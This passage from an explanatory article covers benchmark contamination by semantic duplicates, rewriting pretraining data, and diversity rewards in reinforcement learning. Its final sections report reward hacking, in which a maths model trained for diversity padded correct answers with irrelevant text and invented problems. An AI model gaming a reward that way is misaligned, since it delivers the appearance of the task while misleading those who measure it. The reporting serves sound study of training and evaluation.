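To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark from a related area to see whether any gain extended beyond the training benchmark. The controls were True Detective, another set of mysteries, for MuSR; ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, for ZebraLogic; and HumanEval for MBPP.

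| Training data | Half with duplicates | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR:** none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates (3 kinds) | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| **ZebraLogic:** none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Semantic duplicates (4 kinds) | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
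| **MBPP:** none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The clearest result comes from MuSR, a benchmark whose stories were generated by a program from small trees of facts. Spiesberger and colleagues made semantic duplicates by generating new stories from the same trees or slightly altered ones. Training on these duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points, and by as much as 22, on stories with no duplicates in the training data. Memorization of particular questions can't explain that gain. The model had apparently learned how this kind of story works, but the skill did not carry over to True Detective, a pattern the researchers call shallow generalization.

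Similar subject matter alone did not improve accuracy much. When the model was trained on the texts closest to MuSR in the corpus, none of which were duplicates, its accuracy stayed between 65% and 69%. The quality of the worked answers also mattered. With answers by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy rose only to about 82%, so some of the gain probably came from copying a good solver's method.

ZebraLogic is an exception. Exact duplicates helped, but semantic duplicates hardly did, and one version lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on both halves. That version combined new wording, reordered clues and substituted categories, such as shapes for colours. The researchers tentatively suggest that these changes made the puzzles and their worked answers too different from the real test. Olmo 3 had also already trained on copies of about half the puzzles, which made it a poor starting point for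 the experiment.

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on the unseen half of MBPP by 7 points, only about one and a half standard errors, and on the control, HumanEval, by almost 12. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, an earlier version of the study, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) suggested that these duplicates were varied enough to require some real generalization. That is plausible because the duplicates included several different solutions to each task, and a model trained on varied solutions may simply get better at writing short Python functions.

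### A more realistic dose

In these experiments the models trained on nothing but duplicates, whereas real training data contains few. To estimate a natural rate, the researchers used the MBPP search, where about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates:

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000

They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. They trained three models on this data for ten passes and tested them on the other 125 questions.

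| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised the score on unseen questions by 10 to 11 points in each model. The Olmo result is the weakest because the duplicates had made no difference by halfway through training, and part of the final gap came from the model without duplicates getting worse. Both Qwen models showed a significant gain by the halfway point.

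The duplication rate is realistic for a single question but perhaps not for a whole benchmark. It comes from MBPP, whose tasks are everyday programming exercises, while the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. All 125 questions had duplicates at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data. The result deserves attention, but it doesn't justify subtracting 10 points from every published score.

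### Control benchmarks

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report a control benchmark next to each target benchmark. If the target score rises and the control score doesn't, the gain is probably specific to the target.

Suppose a new version of a model improves from 60% to 78% on a benchmark of logic problems, but from 58% to 60% on a control set of similar problems from another source.

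target gain − control gain = 18 − 2 = 16 points

A general improvement in logic should have raised both scores, so most of the gain needs another explanation, such as duplicates in the training data. If the control had risen to 74%, the difference would be only 2 points, and a general improvement would be the more likely explanation. With 200 questions in each benchmark, the standard error of the difference is nearly 7 points, so a 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though a 5-point gap could easily be.

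The test depends on a good control, and the study's controls were imperfect, as its authors acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, where guessing gives about 24%, so it could solve only about 6% of the mysteries without guessing. If training had doubled that share, the score would have risen by only about 4 points, roughly the size of the statistical noise. ARC-Challenge, another control, consists of science questions, so a model could get much better at logic puzzles without improving on it.

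A rise in the control score is also ambiguous. HumanEval and MBPP both consist of short Python tasks, and a corpus full of programming exercises is likely to contain duplicates of tasks from both. If both scores rise, the model may have become better at programming in general, or the same exercises may have prepared it for both tests.

### Contamination or practice

Many semantic duplicates were probably written independently of the benchmark, because people who write programming exercises keep coming up with the same ones. The earlier version of the study calls this "independent reinvention". According to Leech, in *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, at least 3 of the 15 questions in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, already had close variants online when the contestants sat it. Yang and colleagues had recommended new, one-time exams as a remedy for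 contamination. These prevent leaks, but their questions can still match existing ones by coincidence.

Whether a training item that matches a test question by coincidence counts as contamination depends on the definition. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have kept the item out of the training data. It would have for a reworded or translated test question, which they call direct contamination, but not for an exercise that someone else invented. They separately define distributional contamination, in which a new question follows a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning. In their view, earlier exposure is a problem only if it lets the model reach its score without the ability that the score is supposed to measure.

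*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) considers a model that has seen either 3 or 10,000 problems of the GSM8K type. After 3, the next problem may still take several steps of reasoning, but after 10,000 it may need only a familiar pattern. Yang and colleagues found a borderline case in GSM8K, where a test question about the ages of Emil's relatives has nearly the same structure as a training question about Diane's. They left open whether such pairs count as contamination.

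Whether training data counts as contamination therefore depends on the claim being made about the model. A developer who says that a model can write routine Python functions can fairly train it on thousands of them, and a high MBPP score supports that claim. But the same score is poor evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar programming problems. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that developers may reasonably try to cover all common tasks in training, and that the resulting models are useful regardless of how well they generalize. They accept this, but reply that developers should then disclose that they are doing so, and that even perfect coverage of known tasks may not amount to an ability to handle new ones. That seems right, and it means that whoever interprets the score has to work out which claim it supports.

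### Old benchmarks in new wording

A developer who suspects that models have memorised a benchmark can also reword the questions and reissue it as a new test. This appeals mainly because it costs much less than writing new questions. The 448 expert-written questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, cost more than $120,000, while a language model can reword an old benchmark for very little.

In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark. They chose ten models that showed no sign of having seen the study's five benchmarks, and contaminated the models by training them on the original questions. In the mild version, they trained the models on the questions once, mixed with 20,000 other examples. In the intensive version, they trained them on the questions alone, three times.

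The researchers compared results question by question. If H is the share of questions on which one set of results is right and the other wrong, then

fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on old questions, clean model on updated questions)

resistance = 1 − H(clean model on updated questions, contaminated model on updated questions)

High fidelity means the update still tests much the same thing. High resistance means having seen the old questions has little effect on results for the updated ones. Overall accuracy can hide both low fidelity and low resistance. If one set of results has only questions 1 and 2 right out of five, and another has only questions 4 and 5 right, both show 40% accuracy. But they agree only on question 3, so H is 0.8 and the score is 0.2.

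These are the average results for some of the updates on MMLU:

| Update | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| Six changes at once | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions that ask for analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Replacing words with synonyms made the test barely more resistant to contamination than leaving it unchanged. Heavier changes increased resistance but altered the test. One rewrite turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Of the 16 methods meant to preserve meaning, none gave significantly more resistance than leaving the questions unchanged on every one of the five benchmarks. Translation into Chinese raised resistance under mild contamination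 from 0.709 to 0.966 on RepliQA, a benchmark about invented people and places, but brought no improvement on the other four.

A reworded benchmark can still show how much a model depends on particular wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using five paraphrases of each question written by GPT-4o mini. On MMLU, 28 of the models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording, 5 did about the same and 1 did better. Across the benchmarks, models changed their answer at least once on an average of roughly 15–30% of the questions. This matters in practice because a user who reworded a question would presumably notice the change. The models date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer without working through the problem. Among the larger models, the more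 accurate ones were also more consistent.

The models' rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Someone who only wants to know which model is better would learn little from the reissued benchmarks.

A lower score on the paraphrases doesn't prove contamination either. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found a similar drop in two small models and attributed it to memorisation or brittleness, which this kind of test can't separate. The new wording may also be harder. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues gave the language model Llama 2 addition problems in seven wordings. It did best with "Find the sum of" and worst with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values". After they trained it on some of the problems, it did better on unseen problems in one wording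 than on trained problems in another, for certain lengths of number. An easier wording can also hide contamination, by making up for the points the model loses when it can't rely on memory.

Angulo and colleagues suggest a stricter procedure in which the evaluator chooses, before testing, changes that should leave the required ability the same, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause. The evaluator then reports scores on both the original and changed questions. They treat a gap larger than chance as evidence, but not proof, that the model relies on a familiar pattern.

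Even this procedure tests a model on variations of a problem it may already know. Lunardi and colleagues kept the answer options and their order, so each paraphrase required the same knowledge as the original. In the MuSR experiment, the models did well on new stories with new facts but showed no clear progress on True Detective. Testing ability on a new kind of problem requires writing questions that need a different method and checking the answers. The analysis questions in Sun and colleagues' study partly met this need. One original question asked for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, and its replacement asked how that reaction compares with other neutralisations. A language model wrote both the new questions and their answers, and some answers were wrong, so a person would have to check them before the benchmark could be used.

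## Reworded text as new training data

Developers also reword text to get more of it. Language models learn mostly through pretraining, which trains them to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a huge collection of text. Good web text is running short, and models learn less from each extra pass over the same text. Many developers therefore have a language model rewrite documents as encyclopedia entries, tutorials or questions and answers, and train on both versions. Rewriting every document ten times would turn 10 billion tokens into 110 billion, and most filters that remove duplicates from training data would let the rewrites through.

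### Three levels of deduplication

The simplest filter is exact hashing. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short number, and identical documents get the same number. The filter keeps one document for each number. Changing a single comma changes the number, so the filter keeps every reworded copy. *MAP-Neo* (2024), a report on an open language model, describes exact deduplication as a separate step from the search for near-duplicates.

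MinHash finds documents with similar wording by estimating their Jaccard similarity, J. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) gives these settings for a multilingual corpus:

1. Split each document into overlapping runs of five characters.
2. Apply 112 hash functions to every run and keep the smallest value from each function. These 112 values are the document's signature.
3. Divide the signature into 14 bands of eight values. Two documents that agree on a whole band become a candidate pair.
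4. Estimate the similarity of each candidate pair from the signatures, group documents linked by a similarity of at least 0.8, and keep one per group.

A hash function in effect shuffles the runs of two documents into a random order. The smallest values match only if the first run in that order is one the documents share, which has probability J. A whole band therefore matches with probability J^8, and

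probability of becoming a candidate pair = 1 − (1 − J^8)^14

Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 have a 92% chance of becoming a candidate pair, but at 0.5 the chance is only 5%. The parking sentence and its synonym-swapped copy share 45 of 114 distinct five-character runs, a similarity of 0.39. Their chance is less than 1%, and even if they became a candidate pair, the copy would be kept because their similarity is below the threshold. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which sets an even stricter threshold of 0.95 for its training samples, acknowledges that paraphrases and translations can have low Jaccard similarity. The method is better at catching web pages that differ only in a few template fields, the use described in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021).

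The third level compares embeddings. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) embedded each document with a small language model and sorted the embeddings into 11,000 clusters. Within each cluster, it calculated the cosine similarity of every pair and treated pairs above a threshold as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, it kept the item least similar to the cluster's centre. Using k clusters of equal size cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of k, but the filter never compares two copies that land in different clusters.

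Abbas and colleagues count sentences with swapped synonyms as semantic duplicates, so this filter should catch light paraphrases. Heavier rewrites may get through, depending on the threshold and the embedding model. Most of the Chinese translations did in Yang and colleagues' test of a mainly English model. But a strict threshold could delete most of the rewrites that the developer had just paid for.

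### More tokens and more variety without new facts

*KItCAT* (2026) reproduces a prompt for generating paraphrases that differ substantially from the original and from each other in vocabulary, structure and style. The model must not add, remove or alter any fact. If it follows these instructions, adding nine such paraphrases makes the corpus ten times as long without changing its factual content.

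Rewording also raises simple diversity scores, such as the share of a corpus's trigrams that are distinct. Two identical copies of the parking sentence contain 28 trigrams, of which 14 are distinct, so the score is 50%. If the synonym-swapped version replaces the second copy, 24 of the 28 are distinct and the score rises to 86%.

Embeddings can reveal some of this hidden repetition. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of increasing size. In a deduplicated corpus of 192 million educational web pages, similarity rose at a predictable rate at first and then much faster. In a corpus of 44 million machine-rewritten documents, the faster rise began at about a tenth of the sample size. This suggests the rewritten corpus is less varied, although the comparison covers only one such corpus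 and one embedding model.

### The data-processing inequality

Let W be the facts about the world, S the source text and R the rewrite. The mutual information I(W; S) measures how much S reduces a reader's uncertainty about W. If the rewriter knows nothing about W beyond what is in S, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; S)

To prove it, write the information that S and R together give about W in two ways:

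I(W; S, R) = I(W; S) + I(W; R | S)

I(W; S, R) = I(W; R) + I(W; S | R)

The last term in the first line is the information about W that the rewrite adds for someone who already has the source. It is zero because the rewriter had no information about W beyond the source. The last term in the second line can't be negative, so I(W; R) can't exceed I(W; S).

For example, the parking sentence doesn't give the vote count. A rewriter with no other source could add "by nine votes to four", which would be new text but only a guess. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes the general point that randomness adds no information unless it depends on something correlated with the facts. The inequality also applies to a rewrite of a rewrite. If each round lost 2% of the remaining facts, about 82% of the original facts would be left after ten rounds, and further rewriting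 could not recover the rest.

Most rewriters do know something else. If M is what the model learned from its own training, the bound becomes

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; S, M)

A model that had learned the vote count from other text could add it correctly. The count could then be new to the corpus even though it already existed elsewhere. Other outside sources also loosen the bound, such as a program that runs generated code and discards what fails.

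The inequality does not account for how easily a reader can use the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted and decrypted versions carry the same information, because a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, but the decrypted version is far more useful to a person. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a learner with limited computing power can gain from transformed data. A rewrite with no new facts might therefore still help a model learn, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

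### Evidence that rewording helps

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in *Rephrasing the Web*. They used the language model Mistral-7B to rewrite web text in several styles and mixed the rewrites with the originals in equal parts. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens in total. Training on 85 billion tokens of real text plus rewrites gave an average score of 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.4% for the same real text alone and 47.3% for twice as much real text.

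Maini and colleagues concluded that the rewrites sped up learning but could not teach "new knowledge". Their result on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, may be a partial exception, because the score rose from 34.1% with real text to 44.0% with rewrites alone. The researchers suggest that Mistral may have corrected errors as it rewrote the text, in which case some information came from Mistral.

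In a smaller experiment, they also did what a spinning program does, replacing words with synonyms or deleting words at random. Models trained on the results predicted unseen text significantly worse than models trained on real text and proper rewrites, so different wording alone can't explain the benefit.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese model, compares rewriting with repetition on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The developers continued training an early version of the model in three ways:

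| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiki text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

Replacing the original with a single rewrite gave 3.63 points of the 5.18-point gain, and using ten different rewrites gave the rest. The developers checked that each rewrite matched its source in meaning, which limits how much the rewriter could have added but doesn't rule out additions. They also applied the method to other collections of factual text, rewriting each at most twice, and they still list factual accuracy and hallucination as challenges.

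*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports a broader comparison by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and so has an interest in the result. The company trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over 14 benchmarks. Two passes over the same 10 billion tokens of good web text gave 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with rewrites of the same pages gave 49.2%. Replacing it with rewrites of different, lower-quality pages gave 48.6%, although those pages must have contained more new information. In a related experiment, 20 billion tokens of natural text without repeats gave 46.2%.

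Part of the benefit of rewriting may come from format, since benchmarks consist of questions and only about 3% of web text is conversational. When the researchers raised the share of natural conversational text from 3.67% to 50%, without any rewriting, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 44.1%, a small part of the gain from the rewrites.

The rewriter's knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Of four rewriters with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the one with the lowest benchmark score produced the best training data. Size mattered more among smaller rewriters. Rewrites by models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters led to accuracies of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. But all of these rewriters had presumably trained on far more than the experiment's 10 billion tokens, so they could all have added knowledge of their own.

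### A rewriter with almost no outside knowledge

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, largely removed that possibility. They pretrained a rewriter on one pass over 5 billion tokens of web text. To teach it to follow instructions, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 documents (about 7 million tokens) rewritten by a stronger model. They used the rewriter to turn the same web text into maths explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. They then trained new models the same size as the rewriter on various mixtures of originals and rewrites.

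They measured the average number of bits each model used to encode a byte of unseen text. Models that predict text better use fewer bits. At every size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the best run on the originals alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of rewrites in the best mixture rose from 13% at the smallest training budget to 71% at the largest.

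This is the best evidence here that rewording can help without supplying new facts. The 7 million tokens from the stronger model did add some outside information, but they amounted to only 0.14% of the original text. The result doesn't show which feature of the rewrites helped. Training on several versions of a document may make a model more likely to learn what they have in common, rather than memorise the exact words of one repeated version.

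### Where the gains run out

Rewrites usually work best as training data when mixed with original text. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), two published rewriting methods did poorly when models trained on their output alone. Adding an equal amount of high-quality original text raised both above the unmodified-text baseline, but adding random originals was less reliable. Maini and colleagues found that models trained only on rewrites got worse at predicting many kinds of real text, probably because the rewrites lacked the typos, odd symbols and formatting of actual web pages.

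Rewriting the same documents more times also brings diminishing returns. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) tentatively attributes this to repeated topics, since a model that isn't given a topic tends to return to the same points. Specifying a topic gave better results, especially once the synthetic text was more than 100 times as long as the original. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of varying the prompts levelled off at about 20 billion tokens.

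*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a Portuguese study, found that rewriting helped most when the source text was already good, though this pattern was weaker in the smaller of its two models. The study did not repeat its training runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Kazdan and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble with larger models. They compared the changes that a document and its translation would make to a model's parameters during training. In weak models the changes depended mainly on surface features such as the language, but in stronger models the two versions pushed the parameters in similar directions. A translation therefore acts more like an exact copy as models improve. They estimate the effective number of documents as

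effective number = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of a document's distinctive effect on the model that comes from its meaning. Ten million documents that express 1 million meanings are worth about 5 million independent documents if ρ is 0.1, but only about 1 million if ρ is 0.9.

The formula rests on simplified assumptions, and Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to test it with real paraphrases. Roberts and colleagues trained a model with 22 billion parameters on a mixture containing 32% rewrites. Its loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained with the same computing power on natural text alone. The rewrites came from an outside model trained with about ten times as much computing power, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge. Rewriting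 evidently still helps at that size, but the result doesn't show what happens in much larger models.

### Three questions for a data audit

An audit of a rewritten corpus should check separately whether the text is new, whether the information is new, and whether a model learns more from it. Spun text is newly worded, but it adds no information and a model learns nothing more from it. The rewrites that Roberts and colleagues made from their 5 billion tokens are also newly worded and add almost no information, but a model does learn more from them.

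The auditor can answer the first question by deduplicating the data and reporting the method and threshold. To answer the second, the auditor can sample the rewrites, list every claim in them that is not in the source, and check whether each one is true. True additions came from the rewriter or another outside source, and false ones add new errors to the corpus. If there are no additions, the rewrites contain no new information, however different they look.

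The third question calls for a held-out training comparison, in which the auditor trains otherwise identical models on different data and tests them on material that none of them has seen. One model gets the source text, repeated as often as necessary, and another gets the source text plus the rewrites. A third, with fresh natural text in place of the rewrites, shows how much ordinary new material would have helped. The test must not appear in the training data, even in reworded form. In the main BeyondWeb comparison, the gain from rewriting was

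49.2 − 45.5 = 3.7 percentage points

Training each model several times shows how much of such a gap could be due to chance. Maini and colleagues, for example, averaged their results over three runs.

A fair comparison also counts the compute used for rewriting. Roberts and colleagues estimate that training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, and that a rewriter of the same size uses about 4N to produce a token. A rewritten token therefore takes about 10N operations, two-thirds more than a natural one. *RePro* (2025) gave the natural-text model extra training that used as much compute as the rewriting. That model trained for 115.2 billion tokens on the best 28.8 billion from a pool of 72 billion, but the model whose data included rewrites still did better in all five categories of tasks.

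Whether rewriting text works better than repeating it can depend on the test and the amount of training. In Roberts and colleagues' experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, rewrites improved results on maths and code at every training budget. On general question answering, repeating the original text worked better until the budget exceeded the equivalent of six passes.

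## Training a model to score high on novelty

A trained model's responses can lack variety too. The last stage of training a language model is usually reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This raises quality but tends to narrow the range of responses. In an example from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked six times to name a well-received book that often appears in top book lists. It named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time.

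One remedy is to add a diversity score to the reward. The score is an originality check that compares each response with the model's other responses to the same prompt. Because the model is trained to raise this score, Goodhart's law applies to it.

### Why unrelated text scores well

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, designed a reward of this kind. Their method turns each response into an embedding of length 1 and arranges the cosine similarities of all pairs in a square matrix. The diversity score is the determinant of that matrix, which is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span when drawn as arrows. For two responses with cosine similarity c, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and c in the other two places, so

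diversity = 1 × 1 − c × c = 1 − c²

Identical responses score 0 and unrelated ones score 1. With some invented but plausible similarities, two responses to a maths problem might score as follows:

| The two responses | Cosine similarity | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| The same solution, slightly reworded | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Two different methods | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| The same solution, each followed by unrelated text | 0.30 | 0.91 |

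Two genuine solutions to the same problem share its subject, numbers and answer, which limits how far apart their embeddings can be. Unrelated text is not limited this way, so it raises the novelty score more than a new method does.

The determinant does fix a weakness of simpler scores such as average distance. Suppose a model gives four responses that form two identical pairs, and the pairs have nothing in common. Four of the six comparisons show the maximum distance of 1, so the average is 0.67, while the determinant is 0. Chen and colleagues saw this difference when they trained models to recommend a city to visit and sampled each one 100 times. The model trained without a diversity reward recommended Tokyo 97 times. The model rewarded for average distance recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. The model rewarded for the determinant recommended eleven cities, none more than 45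 times.

### Correct answers followed by padding

The determinant failed differently on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Chen and colleagues rewarded a small maths model for correct final answers and for diversity. The model learned to solve the problem and then write something irrelevant. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver ones. The model correctly gave her total as 110, then started on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

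The researchers tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity term by the response's similarity to the prompt, so that text on another subject would score lower. The model then padded its answers with material that resembled the prompt. For example, after working out that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to five hours a week, it invented and solved a second problem about walking Bobby's dog.

Both tricks worked because the correctness check covered only the final answer. Every correct response earned the same credit, so the model could vary the rest of the text without losing any. The incentive to do so also grows as the model improves, because when all its responses to a problem are correct, their rewards differ only through the diversity term.

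The padding did not appear when the researchers replaced the answer check with a reward model, a separate model that rates the quality of the whole response. The diversity reward then left accuracy on GSM8K almost unchanged, at 76.3% compared with 76.8% without it, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in ten tries rose from 87.9% to 91.2%. This share is a better test of useful variety than any diversity score, because padding can't improve it. A rival method that favours unlikely responses raised the share of distinct four-word runs from 32% to 86%, but its model solved only 80.4% of the problems in ten tries.

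A reward model penalizes noise, but a large enough diversity reward can outweigh the penalty. In training, the score is the logarithm of the determinant, which falls without limit as responses become identical. To keep it stable, the researchers add 1 to each diagonal entry, which changes the determinant for two responses from 1 − c² to 4 − c². Lowering c from 0.95 to 0.3 then raises the logarithm by 0.23 instead of 2.23. If they add only 0.1, the increase is 1.29, more than five times as large.

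They tested these settings on general instructions. Reducing the addition from 1 to 0.5 increased variety and slightly improved quality. Reducing it to 0.1 raised the share of distinct four-word runs from 69% to 96%, but the average quality rating fell from 6.56 to 3.44, even though a reward model was rating every response in full.

### Curiosity and random images

Researchers who train agents to play games met a similar problem earlier. Many games give points so rarely that an agent has little to learn from, so some researchers added a reward for curiosity. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a forerunner of its own novelty reward. One well-known version, from 2017, rewards an agent for failing to predict what happens next. In a maze, this encourages exploration because the agent can predict a corridor after seeing it a few times and then gets no reward for returning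 to it.

A television that shows random images never becomes predictable, so an agent that finds one in the maze can keep earning the reward by watching it and may stop looking for the exit. Researchers called this the noisy-TV problem. A method from 2019 reduced it by having the agent predict a fixed network's output for the current image, which removes chance from what the agent has to predict. The irrelevant maths problem in the Gretchen response had much the same effect as the television, since a model can always find more unrelated text.

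### Novelty credit only for correct answers

An obvious fix is to give no novelty credit to wrong answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this conditional shaping and use it in their DIVER method, described in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. They measure diversity either by how little a response's n-grams overlap with those of the other responses or by the share of its formulas that appear in no other response.

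One experiment compared four ways of giving the novelty reward. When all responses or only wrong ones could earn it, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but the model could still earn the reward for varied mistakes, and accuracy didn't recover. Only limiting the reward to correct responses worked well.

The team also claims to prove that adding this diversity reward can't change which behaviour is best, whatever the reward's weight. The reward is the sum of the changes in diversity from one token to the next. The claim would hold if those changes cancelled out by the end, but they add up to the diversity of the finished response. Suppose the weight is 2 and a correct answer earns 1 point. Ignoring a small discount for length, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.9 earns 1.8, while a correct one with a diversity of 0.1 earns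 only 1.2. The method therefore has to rely on the restriction to correct answers to keep diversity from outweighing correctness.

DIVER also caps the reward and gradually reduces its weight. With these measures, its best version averaged 43.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for similar training without a diversity reward. But the correctness check again covers only the extracted answer, so the padded Gretchen response would still qualify. If a solution's four formulas all appear elsewhere, its formula diversity is 0. Adding six irrelevant formulas raises it to 6/10, or 0.6. There is some evidence that such padding was uncommon. When a language model ranked the responses of several methods for logic, relevance, completeness and efficiency, it put DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases.

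ExTra applies the same restriction to embeddings:

novelty = 1 − highest cosine similarity to another correct response

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0. Each response is compared with the model's other responses in the same batch and with a memory of recent correct ones. Hu and colleagues tested this reward alone with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, accuracy on a single try rose from 47.1% to 51.1%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries rose from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts failed attempts from promising intermediate steps, reached 52.0% and 73.2%.

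When the full method measured novelty by four-word runs instead of embeddings, accuracy on a single try was only 1 point lower, but the share of problems solved within 16 tries was 5 points lower. This is probably because a reworded solution counts as novel under the four-word measure even if it solves the problem the same way.

The weight of the novelty reward mattered even more. Raising it to five times the default lowered the results to 41.6% and 60.9%, well below those of ordinary training. Wrong answers still received no reward, so restricting rewards to correct answers isn't enough to make a strong novelty reward safe. The results may have fallen because the model learned unusual routes to correct answers that were less reliable on new problems. If the answer is right, ExTra doesn't check whether a new route is valid, relevant or better than the old one.

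### Quality gates and penalties

Many prompts have no correct answer to check against, so MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, uses a quality gate based on a reward model's ratings. The model being trained answers each prompt in six numbered roles, with an instruction such as "You are role 1". Each response can earn diversity credit for its distance from the nearest of the other five.

To set the gate, the original model answers every prompt five times before training, and the reward model rates the answers:

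threshold = lowest rating + α × (highest rating − average rating)

A response rated below the threshold earns no diversity credit. The threshold can be lenient. If the five ratings were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α were 0.5, the threshold would be 3.5, below the original model's average of 5. The total reward also includes credit for quality, which still favours better responses, and penalties for excessive length, switching languages and formatting faults.

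The researchers compared the gated reward with simpler ones. In the table, accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks, and diversity is the average cosine distance between responses to open questions.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy in roles | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
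| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Gated diversity (MoDA) | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

A diversity of 0.993 means that the average cosine similarity was 0.007. Several answers to the same question should have more in common than that, so a nearly perfect score is a sign of a problem. Adding quality and diversity together worked at a weight of 1 and failed completely at 10. MoDA used a weight of 100 and kept its accuracy, which suggests that the gate makes the results much less sensitive to the choice of weight.

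Some of the variety was useful. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original model. The book question got a different title in each of the six roles, although four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight" (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

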